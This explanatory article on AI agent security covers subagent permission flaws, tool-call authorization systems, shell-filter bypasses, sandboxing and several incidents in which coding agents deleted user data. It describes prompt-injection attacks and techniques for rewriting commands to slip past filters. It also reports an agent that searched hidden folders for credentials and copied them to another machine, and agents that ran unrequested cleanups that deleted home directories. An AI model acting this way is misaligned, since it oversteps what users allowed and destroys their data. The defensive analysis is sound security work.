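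The rows marked "allow" belong in the test too, because a program that refused everything would pass the other three. Including the chat command as a third way of starting a subagent adds four rows, two of which OpenClaw must refuse. Of the five rows it must refuse in this larger table, version 2026.3.1 refused one, 2026.3.2 refused three, and 2026.3.7 refused all five.

### Control over siblings

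In OpenClaw, a leaf is a subagent at the lowest level, which shouldn't start or manage others. But leaves kept the tool for managing subagents. A leaf could use it on any session its parent controlled except the leaf's own, because OpenClaw checked the request against the parent's sessions instead of those the leaf had started. According to OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), a sandboxed leaf could therefore stop a sibling or give it new instructions, which the sibling would carry out with its own, broader set of tools.

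In the support desk, this would let a hijacked diagnostics subagent direct the billing subagent. The payments server would receive a call from the right program with a valid token, and only the limits in that token would restrict the refund.

This flaw, CVE-2026-32915, shows that the inheritance rule is incomplete. The leaf was given its parent's control over all the parent's children. That control didn't exceed the parent's permissions, but the leaf's own role called for none. Version 2026.3.11 removes the management tool from leaves by default, limits other subagents to managing their own descendants, and rejects requests to steer or stop anything else.

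The same release fixed a similar flaw in a tool for checking a session's status. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-32918 Detail*, the tool accepted any session's identifier, so a sandboxed subagent could read or change data belonging to its parent or siblings. That data included the choice of model, so an attacker might have switched another agent to a model that follows injected instructions more readily.

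### Limits on depth and number

A subagent may be under limits on how deep the chain can go, how many children it can have, which agents it can start and which sessions it can control. GCVE's *GHSA-Q3JJ-46PQ-826R* (2026) reports that an ACP child could also start without these limits. Since version 2026.4.22, OpenClaw has worked out the child's limits when it starts an ACP session, saved them with the session and enforced the caps on depth and active children. Going by the version numbers, this fix came about seven weeks after ACP's sandbox check. The developers had repaired one inherited restriction on the ACP route without checking the others, so the remaining restrictions need test tables like the one for the sandbox.

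Limits on children also need some arithmetic. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives the current defaults as five levels of subagents and five active children per agent. If every agent used its full allowance, the tree would contain

5 + 5² + 5³ + 5⁴ + 5⁵ = 3,905 subagents.

Giving each child a fresh limit does little to control the total, because every agent can stay within its own limit while the total grows. In practice, a separate cap on the whole system prevents this, by default letting eight agents run at once. A company should also set a limit that the entire tree shares.

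### Why severity scores differ

Public databases disagree widely about how serious these flaws are. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from 0 to 10 from answers to fixed questions about how difficult an attack is, what access the attacker needs first and how much harm follows. CVE-2026-32048, the original sandbox flaw, has at least four scores. One comes from GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026), another from GitLab's separate entry under the CVE number, and a third from VulnCheck, the company that assigned the number:

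| Source | Score | CVSS version | Attack difficulty | Access needed first | Harm beyond the flawed component | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, advisory entry | 5.8 (medium) | 3.1 | Low | None | Yes | Some unauthorized changes |
| GitLab, CVE entry | 7.5 (high) | 3.1 | High | Some | No | Severe in every respect |
| VulnCheck, in OSV | 7.7 (high) | 4.0 | High | Some | No | Severe in every respect |

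The fourth score, which the security company Intruder lists as primary, is 9.9. The 7.5 becomes a 9.9 if an assessor decides that the attack is easy and that the harm extends beyond the flawed component. Both are matters of judgment. An escape from a sandbox looks like harm to something outside it, but an assessor who regards OpenClaw and its sandbox as one component would say the harm stays within that component. The 5.8 apparently counts only the loss of a restriction, not what an attacker could do afterwards.

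Severity scores also depend on the CVSS version. For the leaf that could steer its siblings, the GitHub advisory lists 8.8 ("high") under version 3.1, while NVD's *CVE-2026-32915 Detail* shows VulnCheck's score of 9.3 ("critical") under version 4.0, based on essentially the same answers. Version 4.0 can also produce a lower score. Tenable's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) lists 4.3 for the missing limits under version 3 and 2.3 under version 4.0.

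A company can judge its risk from CVE-2026-32048 better by its own settings than by any of these severity scores. The flaw only helps an attacker if a sandboxed agent can start an unsandboxed one, so it gives them nothing when every agent has a sandbox or none does. If the sandboxed agent reads messages from strangers and the unsandboxed one has the company's passwords, even 7.7 is probably too low.

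### Whose settings the child should get

Software that starts a child can use the parent's settings, the child's own, or the stricter of the two for each restriction. Using the child's own lets an operator design specialists, but it caused OpenClaw's original sandbox flaw. Using the parent's prevents that kind of escape, but gives a child with a small job everything its parent has. Taking the stricter setting avoids both problems. Suppose the diagnostics subagent starts a helper to look up error messages:

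| Restriction | Parent | Helper's own settings | Stricter of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off | On |
| Tools | Read files, run commands | Read files, search the web | Read files |
| Folders | Logs | Logs and source code | Logs |
| Commands | Ask a person first | Never ask | Ask a person first |
| Levels of subagents below it | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The helper gets only the tools and folders that appear in both lists. The last row is 0 because the helper uses up its parent's one remaining level.

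In this case the helper can't search the web, so it can't do its job. The software should report that before it starts the helper, rather than drop a restriction to make the task possible. For example, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, when a restricted sender's agent asks for an ACP child, OpenClaw refuses if it can't enforce the inherited limits on tools and files.

Some settings also have no obvious order of strictness. For example, one agent may ask a person before each action while another sends each action to an automatic classifier. The developer has to rank them in advance or apply both checks.

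ZeroClaw, another agent program, enforces this rule when it creates a subagent. The subagent starts with its parent's list of permitted tools, and ZeroClaw accepts only changes that narrow the list. Subagents can't start subagents of their own. If a developer forgets a setting, the child keeps the parent's restrictions, whereas a forgotten check in OpenClaw's original design left the child without them.

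A harder objection is that the inheritance rule, read literally, forbids the support desk. The coordinator can't use a shell or make refunds, but its subagents can. Giving the coordinator those tools to satisfy the rule would make it more dangerous, since it reads customers' tickets. The rule makes more sense if "access" includes what the parent may delegate as well as what it may use itself. The coordinator's grant can then include refunds on one customer's charges, even though the coordinator has no refund tool.

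OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* describes an exception of this kind. An operator can forbid an intake agent to run commands but still let it hand work to a particular coding agent that can run them. The operator grants this permission in the settings, so the model can't request it in a tool call. The permission exempts the coding agent only from the intake agent's own list of forbidden tools. Sandbox restrictions still apply, and the coding agent can't pass the permission to a third agent. An attacker who hijacks the intake agent can still ask the coding agent to run something harmful, so the operator should treat the two as a single agent with the powers of both.

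Restrictions may also change while a subagent is running. When a subagent starts, OpenClaw copies the rules that apply to the sender of the request, and the subagent generally keeps that copy even if the operator later tightens the sender's rules. Current system-wide and sandbox restrictions still apply. An operator who tightens a sender's rules in an emergency should also stop any subagents already working for that sender.

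### Claude Code and Codex

In two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a subagent inherits some settings from its parent and takes others from its own configuration. The details below come from Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026 and OpenAI's as of June.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or sandbox setting | The parent's in its more permissive modes; otherwise mostly the child's own | The parent's, unless the child's file sets its own; choices made during the session override the file |
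| Connections to tool servers | The parent's, plus any in the child's file | The parent's, unless the child's file sets its own |
| Default levels of subagents | 3 | 1 |
| Default number at once | 20 running | 6 open |

Claude Code has several permission modes, including one that asks the user before most actions, one that accepts file edits automatically and one that bypasses permission prompts. According to Anthropic, if the main conversation accepts edits automatically or bypasses prompts, every subagent runs in the same mode, even if its own file sets a more careful one. If the main conversation is in the mode that asks, the subagent runs in the mode set in its file. Since version 2.1.267, the file can't set the bypass mode in this case, but it can set the mode that accepts edits automatically, which gives the subagent more freedom than its parent.

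A subagent's file can also connect it to tool servers that the main conversation can't use. This can keep a rarely used server out of the main conversation, but a review of the parent's tools won't show everything its subagents can do. Claude Code doesn't accept tool servers or permission modes from subagents in plugins, which blocks the most obvious way for an outsider to supply such a file.

The most dependable restriction in Claude Code is a deny rule in the settings, such as one that blocks a particular command. Claude Code enforces it for the main conversation and its subagents in every mode, including bypass. A list of permitted subagent types is less dependable because it works only for an agent that runs as the main conversation. Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's own file.

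Codex gives subagents the parent's current sandbox policy. OpenAI's *Subagents* adds that Codex reapplies any choices the user made during the session, even if the subagent's configuration file conflicts with them. This protects a user who has just tightened the permissions, but it also means that a user who turns off approvals for the session turns them off for a subagent whose file requires them. OpenAI recommends read-only mode for agents that only explore code, but doesn't explain whether a subagent's file could loosen a limit that the parent got from a settings file. A company that relies on such a limit should test it by making the parent read-only in the settings file and having it start a subagent whose own file permits writing.

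Approvals can extend beyond the agent that asked for them. When a Claude Code subagent needs permission, the user sees a prompt with the subagent's name. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it also applies to the main conversation and any other subagents. Those agents may read less trustworthy material, so approving a single call is safer. Agents can't approve each other's requests, because Claude Code never counts a message from another agent as the user's consent.

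## Authorizing each tool call by its arguments

A subagent that stays within its parent's restrictions can still misuse a tool it is supposed to have. A billing subagent, for example, needs the refund tool, so no list of permitted tools can stop it from refunding the wrong person. For every tool call, software has to check whether the agent may use the tool, whether the arguments are well formed, and whether the call is allowed with those values, but many systems skip the third check.

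Suppose the shop adds a destination to its refund tool, because some customers have closed the card they paid with. Text in a ticket then hijacks the billing subagent's model, which writes this call:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"charge": "ch_2207", "amount": 38.00,
               "destination": "acct_7716"}}
```

The billing subagent may use the tool, and all three arguments have the right type and format. But account 7716 belongs to the attacker, and software can discover this only by comparing the account with the shop's record of the customer. Even a token that permits one refund of up to $38 on charge ch_2207 would allow this call, because the token doesn't restrict the destination.

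Some tools rely entirely on the model to decide whether a call is allowed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service benchmarks in which a tool carries out any well-formed call, and the business rules exist only in a document the model is supposed to follow. If the model cancels a non-refundable booking, the cancellation goes through. One of these benchmarks, τ²-bench, simulates ordinary customers. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that a rule-based guard on τ²-bench blocked 551 calls because they were malformed and 572 because they were unauthorized. Of the unauthorized calls, 268 targeted something the customer didn't own.

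### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. Mellafe Zuvic searched specific versions of their public source code for a check that runs after the model calls a tool but before the tool acts, and that refuses the call if its argument values aren't authorized. None of the three had such a check by default.

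| Framework | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, the arguments have the right form | Whether the values are allowed; any human approval |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether the values are allowed; any human approval |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list, and the Stripe key permits that kind of action | Whether the amount, customer, payment and redirect address are right |

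LangChain has callbacks, functions that run when an agent calls a tool. A developer could mistake one for a security check, but its return value doesn't reliably stop the call. In LlamaIndex, a request for a tool that doesn't exist produces an error message for the model instead of a security alert, so an attacker's probing might go unnoticed.

To test the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain's normal code a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The change went through in a simulated payment system, and a similar test worked on LlamaIndex. The finding about Stripe comes only from reading the public code, and Stripe's own remote tool server may check more.

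The audit doesn't classify these gaps as vulnerabilities, which seems fair because a general-purpose framework has no built-in way to tell which accounts belong to a shop's customers. But the framework could block a tool that moves money until the developer supplies an authorization rule.

### A refund through ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, checks each call before the tool runs, without using a model. Suppose the support desk's policy permits refunds on charge ch_2207, to either of the customer's two accounts, up to $50:

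| Stage | What ScopeGate checks | A call it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | A call to a refund tool that the model invented |
| Authorization | Each restricted argument has a permitted value | The refund to account 7716 |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number from 0 to $50 | A refund of $600 |
| Idempotency | Trusted software has supplied a key for this refund | A refund with no key |
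| Default deny | The call has passed every earlier stage | A call that causes an error during the checks |

The attacker's refund fails at the second stage, but the same refund to one of the customer's own accounts would pass all five. The idempotency key is a unique label that lets the payments server recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate only checks that a key is present, so the payments server still has to detect repeats.

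Under default deny, a call goes ahead only if the policy permits it. ScopeGate also fails closed, which means any error in a check counts as a refusal. For example, if the model writes a list where the amount should be, comparing it with the ceiling may cause an error. A program that ignored the error and continued would let attackers bypass the check. Failing closed wouldn't have stopped the "not a number" payment in ScopeGate's early version, because the faulty comparison didn't cause an error.

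Default deny is weaker for arguments than for tools. In the published algorithm, ScopeGate checks only the arguments that the policy restricts. If someone lists the permitted charges but forgets the new destination argument, the refund to account 7716 goes through. Some attacks on AgentCap succeeded because of the same kind of gap. A stricter design would refuse any call with an argument that no rule covers.

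### Where the allowed values come from

The list of permitted accounts protects the shop only if an attacker can't add to it. Suppose the coordinator's model summarizes the ticket, and software copies the account number from that summary into the list. Text that can corrupt the refund call can also corrupt the summary, so the attacker's account could already be on the list when ScopeGate checks it.

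Mellafe Zuvic therefore excludes every policy value that comes from a model, directly or indirectly. This applies to policies written in advance, at the start of a session or in a later refresh by software. At the support desk, ordinary software could look up the customer's charges and accounts when the employee selects the ticket, then keep that list fixed for the session. The customer's record also needs protection, because an agent that can edit it could add an account before the lookup.

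### What the tests show

ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared bypasses, which included invisible characters, lookalike letters and altered tool names. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack it for 40 rounds and gave that model the reason for each refusal. GLM-5.2 made 29 unauthorized attempts, all of which failed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

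These results are good evidence that the code compares values correctly, and the prepared bypasses exposed the "not a number" bug. But any check against a short list should block an account that isn't on it, and samples this small can't rule out a rare bypass. The tests also used rules that suited the attacks, so they don't show whether a company would write the right rules. Ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate how often ScopeGate would interrupt real work.

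ScopeGate also doesn't make models attempt fewer forbidden calls. Cheaper models would still attempt them far more often than flagship models, as they did in the 27-model test.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured attempts and harm separately. Five small models each read an attacker's text and wrote a request. Test software then replayed the same request with a broad token and under three kinds of narrower authorization, so chance differences in the models' output couldn't affect the comparison. Harmful requests succeeded in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions with the broad token, depending on the model, and in none with narrower authorization.

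The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, but about 400 of these failed even with the broad token, so crediting the defence with every failed request would have overstated its effect. As with ScopeGate, the researcher supplied the rules, and these covered only the action and the resource.

### Who writes the rules

A support desk with a few tools can write its rules by hand, but this is much harder for a general assistant whose tasks change all day. Progent, FORGE and PAuth each use a model for some of this work.

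Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model draft rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Before a change takes effect, a solver, which is a program that settles logical formulas, compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

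A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any policy change that would allow a new call needs approval. At the support desk, the first policy might allow the agent only to read ticket 4182. After reading it, the model might propose refunding charge ch_2207, and the employee would have to approve the refund. If text in the ticket had made the model propose refunding a different charge, the employee would have to notice the wrong number.

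Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of completed tasks. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the system approve every policy expansion automatically, so the 1.0% reflects only how well the model drafted rules. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do. In a system with a coordinator and six subagents, one shared policy stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded.

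*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because people make mistakes writing policies by hand, and because malicious text in a tool's result could make an update loosen the limits. The solver detects that loosening, but the protection then depends on whoever approves the update.

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, introduced, can also base a decision on earlier events. Its rules use Datalog, a logic language from database research. The shop's rule about large refunds might look like this:

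```text
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, c, x), 0 < x, x <= 50.
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, c, x), Approved(c, x).
```

The first line allows action a if it refunds an amount x of up to $50 on charge c. The second allows a refund of any amount the employee has approved for that charge. A person can write such rules directly or have a model translate them from ordinary language. If a model translates them, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking before deployment that every requirement has a rule and every rule is based on the requirements.

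On τ²-bench, where the business rules are explicit, FORGE raised agents' average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, partly because agents could correct a call after a refusal. On AgentDojo's varied tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks agents completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

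Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on a group of agents that research drug safety. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests for drug-label data in 15 trials. With it, no unauthorized request succeeded, and all 15 answers were still correct. Each new agent session needed its own approval, so a subagent couldn't use one granted to an earlier session. FORGE can't check actions that bypass the software it monitors, such as a direct network connection.

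Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that general limits are not enough. A $500 limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. Their system, PAuth, derives the permitted calls from the task:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and each server involved receives it.
2. A model on each server translates the task into a short program, which never runs.
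3. Ordinary software uses that program to work out which calls the server should expect, with a formula for each argument.
4. Each server signs the values it returns, so that the next server can verify where they came from.

In one test, the user asked an agent to refund $10 that a friend had just sent. The bank's rule fixed the amount at $10 and required the recipient to be the sender of the matching payment in the bank's signed record. If the agent supplied any other recipient, the bank would ask the user.

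PAuth accepted all 100 benchmark tasks after the researchers made the vague ones specific, and it blocked all 634 calls that departed from a task. With the original wording, 29 of the 100 tasks required a prompt to the user because the text omitted a value or referred to something like a file. "Resolve ticket 4182" has the same problem, so the employee would have to sign a task such as "refund $38 on charge ch_2207", which amounts to approving the refund.

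| System | Who writes the rules | What a rule can use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The operator | The call's arguments | Writing and maintaining the lists |
| Progent | A model, the operator or both | The call's arguments | Approvals that a careless user may grant |
| FORGE | The operator, sometimes with a model's help | Arguments and earlier events | Some legitimate tasks fail |
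| PAuth | A model on each server, from the signed task | Arguments and values signed by servers | Servers must take part, and vague tasks need prompts |

All three alternatives conflict with Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model-written policy when a model helps write the rules. How much this matters depends on what that model reads. Progent's first policy is safer than its later updates because it comes from the user's request, before the agent has seen any outside text. PAuth's translating model reads both the signed task and descriptions of other servers' tools, so a malicious server may be able to influence the rules. A model can also make mistakes without an attacker. PAuth's designers expect these mistakes mostly to block legitimate calls, since a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's exact values.

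Hand-written rules on the payments server are probably the best choice for the support desk, because there are few tools and the shop's database already holds the facts the rules need.

### Open-ended arguments

A system can check an account number against a list of allowed values, but it can't check a reply to a customer this way because no list can contain every acceptable reply. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies valid tool calls that disclose data they shouldn't. Its monitor uses trusted records of each tool's destination, the task's purpose and the source of protected data, and it ignores anything the model writes about its own authority. It can also follow data through known calculations. For example, if a customer's income may be used to calculate a premium for financing but not for marketing, the monitor blocks a marketing call that contains the premium, even if the call doesn't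 include the income itself.

This works less well when a model paraphrases private information, because software may not recognize the new wording. *ToolFence* (2026) has a second model judge each call against the user's request and refuse any it is unsure about. Such a judge can assess ordinary sentences, but it may read excerpts of untrusted text, so an attacker might influence it too. It works better alongside fixed rules than in place of them. Shell commands are also open-ended arguments, and a guard that can't predict their effects may have to refuse them altogether.

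### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

Suppose the billing subagent makes two $30 refunds on a $60 charge. Each is below the $50 limit, so neither needs approval, but together they break the company's rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes violations that are visible in one call's arguments from those that appear only in relation to earlier events. The refunds are the second kind, so stopping them requires a record of the session or of the charge. A record of the charge is safer here because it also includes refunds made in earlier sessions.

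In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that in 22 of 60 runs with a live agent, individually permitted steps combined to exceed what the user had consented to. A guard that compared actions with the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the combination of steps eliminated the failures.

They also prove that some violations can't be detected from a single run without false alarms. For example, suppose a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers Tuesday when Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Wednesday when that appointment is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable on its own, and the leak appears only when someone compares the two runs. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never stops an acceptable one must allow both.

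None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. A single-run monitor could block every offer after the assistant has read the private details, but it would also block many harmless offers. For this task, a simpler solution is a calendar tool that returns only whether each time is free.

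## Checking and containing shell commands

A shell tool usually takes a single argument, the text of a command, so a schema can confirm only that it is text. Software can check a refund's charge, amount and destination against the shop's records, but a command is harder to check because it can do almost anything the computer can, from searching a log to sending a file to a stranger.

The command also runs with the full rights of the shell's account. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, says that an agent on a developer's own machine has no identity separate from the developer's and can do whatever the developer can. That usually includes reading the keys and passwords in the developer's home directory.

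### Why filters misread commands

Many agents have a filter that searches each command for dangerous patterns before the shell receives it. But the shell rewrites the text before it runs anything. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables (named values) with their contents, expands wildcards into lists of files, and can run one command to produce part of another. Even an ordinary log search changes along the way:

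```text
What the filter reads:
grep "timeout" $LOGS/checkout-*.log

What the shell runs:
grep
timeout
/var/log/shop/checkout-04.log
/var/log/shop/checkout-05.log
```

The filter can't determine from this text which files the search will open, because that depends on the value of LOGS and on what the folder contains when the command runs. An attacker can use the same features to write a command that matches none of the filter's patterns but becomes a forbidden command when the shell interprets it. Adding patterns doesn't help much, because there are so many ways to write the same command.

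The shell can also run text that nobody meant as a command. Daniel Vaughan's *Data as Code* (2026) describes a Windows user who lost an entire home directory after asking OpenAI's Codex on 4 August to audit the records of earlier sessions. Those records contained a copy of Codex's safety instructions, which included the destructive command, and the shell ran that copy as code.

### The GuardFall survey

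Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published in June 2026, surveyed eleven popular open-source agents and found that ten could let a destructive command through to the user's computer. Adversa AI sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, but it describes its method in detail. For each agent that had a filter, the researchers ran the filter's code on up to 23 rewritten commands. The rewrites used quotation marks, variables, commands that produce other commands, encoded text, and ordinary programs with destructive options.

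The researchers then tested the real agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They planted instructions in material the agents would read, such as a project's documentation, and checked whether a marker file still existed afterward.

| How the agent protects its shell | Agents | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the raw text for patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | The filters missed nearly every rewritten command, including all 16 for opencode and 22 of 23 for Goose |
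| Splits the command into words and compares them with lists | Cline, Roo-Code | The filters missed 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 |
| Asks a person | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Commands ran unchecked in automatic modes |
| Runs commands in a container, a common kind of sandbox | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The computer was safe until the user turned the container off |
| Works out how the shell will read the command | Continue | None of 21 rewritten commands got through without a person's approval |

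The figure of ten out of eleven therefore covers very different failures. Only five of the ten agents had a filter that the rewritten commands bypassed. Three had no filter, and the two with containers were safe in their default settings. When SWE-agent ran a command to delete everything, it destroyed only its own container. The survey left out closed-source agents such as Claude Code.

An attack also required the model to write the command and the command to run without human approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused direct requests to run a destructive command, but it wrote the same command when the project's files presented it as a routine step. A company that treats its models as untrusted shouldn't rely on those refusals. Automatic approval is common in systems that test code overnight or after every change, because nobody is there to answer a prompt. A project's settings file can sometimes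 turn on automatic approval.

OpenClaw, which wasn't in the survey, has a filter with the same basic flaw. The filter uses an allowlist, a list of the commands that may run. Suwansathit and colleagues found that it relied on software being able to identify a command from its text. Three unrelated features of ordinary systems made this unreliable. A command can continue over several lines, one program can contain many others, and some programs accept shortened names for their options. Fixing the filter for one of these features didn't fix it for the other two.

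### Other ways to control a shell

A deny list blocks known dangerous commands and lets everything else run, so any dangerous form that its author didn't think of gets through. An allowlist is safer. Adversa AI tried the same 13 commands on Cline's filter in two setups, and the filter missed eight with a deny list alone and two with a deny list and an allowlist together. Even with an allowlist, many useful programs can do harm when run with certain options. A developer who allows a common file-search program, for example, may also be allowing it to delete whatever it finds.

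Continue avoids some of these problems by parsing the command fully. It splits the command into the words the shell will use, applies the same rules to any command nested inside another, and always blocks a short list of destructive commands. If a command contains a variable, or passes text to a program that would run it, Continue prompts a person before running the command.

This leads to many unnecessary prompts, because harmless commands use variables too. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips these prompts. In that mode, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run, but even then Continue refused the other six.

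Adversa AI considers Continue's design the only sound defence for an agent that works directly on a developer's computer. That seems too strong, since Adversa AI itself says the design still misses some nested commands and many destructive options. Parsing a command also doesn't reveal what the program will do once it starts. In one of Adversa AI's tests, the agent wrote a routine testing command, which deleted cloud credentials because an outsider had changed the project's build file.

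The support desk could avoid the problem by not giving the diagnostics subagent a shell. The subagent only has to search logs, so a developer could give it a narrow tool for that:

```json
{"name": "search_logs",
 "arguments": {"service": "checkout",
               "from": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z",
               "to": "2026-12-05T10:00:00Z",
               "text": "payment error"}}
```

Before a tool runs a search, software can check the requested service against a list and limit the length of the period searched. The tool has to start the search program directly and pass the search text to it as data, because a shell might run part of any text pasted into a command. TechRadar reports that Codex had a flaw of this kind, through which attackers could steal GitHub tokens by giving a branch (a separate line of work in a project) a malicious name. OpenAI's fix included stricter input checks and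 limits on the tokens.

A second model can review each command for its likely effect. Codex has such a feature, called auto review, which is meant to detect and block risky actions, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. Such a reviewer may detect that a cleanup is unrelated to the user's request, which no list of commands could do, but it has the same weaknesses as ToolFence's judge. Adversa AI didn't test any reviewing models.

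In a sandbox, the operating system blocks forbidden actions regardless of the command that triggers them, so the sandbox doesn't have to interpret the command.

| Option | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deny list | Text of known dangerous commands | Everything else runs |
| Allowlist | Names or text of permitted commands | Permitted programs can have harmful options |
| Full parsing | The command as the shell will read it | Many prompts, and no view inside the programs it starts |
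| Narrow tools | Separate, named arguments | Someone has to build a tool for each kind of task |
| Second model | The command's likely purpose and effect | The model can be wrong, or an attacker can influence it |
| Sandbox | Access to files, networks and other programs | Everything inside it is still exposed |

The log-search tool, running in a sandbox, is probably the best choice for the support desk. A coding agent has to run too many kinds of program for narrow tools to replace its shell. It should work in a sandbox, and a person or a reviewing model should check any command that needs to run outside the sandbox.

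### What a sandbox has to limit

If the diagnostics subagent keeps its shell, its sandbox needs limits of four kinds:

| Limit | Setting for the diagnostics subagent | Damage still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the checkout logs; write only to an empty temporary folder | It can read any passwords or customer data in the logs |
| Network | No connections except its channel to the coordinator | It can send secrets or false findings to the coordinator |
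| Credentials | None | It can use a password that it finds in the logs if some other agent will act for it |
| Processes | No access to other programs; caps on memory, running time and number of processes | It can waste its own allowance and fail to finish |

The sandbox should include only the folders the task needs, and most of those can be read-only. If a folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, Codex recommends letting the agent write there and having it ask for approval when it needs more access. For other folders, it recommends read-only access. OpenAI's documentation defines the writable workspace as the current folder plus temporary folders, so a user who starts an agent in a folder full of unrelated documents may be giving it write access to all of them.

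An agent that can read secrets and connect to any website can send those secrets anywhere. OpenAI advises users to limit Codex to trusted sites and to web requests that fetch data without changing anything. This reduces the risk, but a fetch request can still leak a secret if the web address contains it.

Adversa AI recommends starting agents with a substitute home directory so that they don't come across the credentials in the real one. By itself, this only changes where programs look. The account can still open the real directory by its full path, so the sandbox has to block that too.

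A model may search for credentials without an attacker's help, as one did at PocketOS. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an internal case in which a remote job couldn't read its files. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them to another machine, although the user had only asked it to keep the job running. It is safer to keep credentials outside the sandbox and have a separate program add them to permitted requests.

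Limits on processes stop an agent from shutting down other programs or using up the computer's memory. These limits must also apply to every program that a command starts, just as a subagent must inherit its parent's limits.

The model shouldn't be able to choose any of these container settings. In OpenClaw, the agent's own tool calls set some of them, such as which of the computer's folders the container could open. Two of the advisories about OpenClaw's containers were rated critical and 14 high. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the problem to the framework, which never enforced isolation itself and let the strength of that isolation depend on the container's configuration.

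Sandboxes have bugs too. Smith (2026), in *Codex Sandbox Escapes Show Why Agent Guardrails Can't Live Inside the Agent*, describes two flaws that let code in a downloaded project run on the user's computer without an approval prompt. One worked even in read-only mode. OpenAI has fixed both, but the flaws are a good reason to run agents that read strangers' code on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

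Even a perfect sandbox does not protect the project that a coding agent is editing inside it. The agent can ruin the project or add harmful code that a developer later runs outside the sandbox. Someone should therefore review the agent's changes before they leave the sandbox.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and within days three users had publicly described serious data losses. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, lost almost all the files on a Mac on 10 July. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the files were reportedly deleted by a subagent that reviewed the main agent's work. During a cleanup, the subagent made an error with the value of HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and ran a command to delete that directory. Shumer stopped it, but much of the directory was already gone.

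*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes the other two cases. The developer Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live database when the model ran tests that cleared the database's tables. Joey Kudish, also a developer, said the model finished its task correctly and then began an unrequested cleanup. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which began deleting files from Kudish's home directory. Kudish recovered them from backups.

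The path in Kudish's case was part of a handoff, and apparently nothing validated it. The subagent may have had no other information about which folder to clean. The software that started the subagent could have checked that the path was inside the project, or given the subagent a sandbox that covered only the project.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the deletions most commonly happened when Codex had full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no auto review (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to change HOME to point to a temporary directory, made "an honest mistake", and deleted the real home directory instead. This could happen if, for example, the model changed HOME in one shell and ran the cleanup in another, where HOME still had its original value.

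A mistake about the home directory could explain Shumer's loss and possibly Kudish's, but not the cleared tables in Lemos's database. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI considers such deletions extremely rare. The company had investigated only "a handful of reports", which can't establish how often the deletions happen.

OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before the release. One of its tests places a user's changes among the files a model has to edit, and measures how well the model avoids overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 on a combined measure that also required the model to do the task correctly. OpenAI had added prompts urging caution for earlier models, but it relied on training for GPT-5.6.

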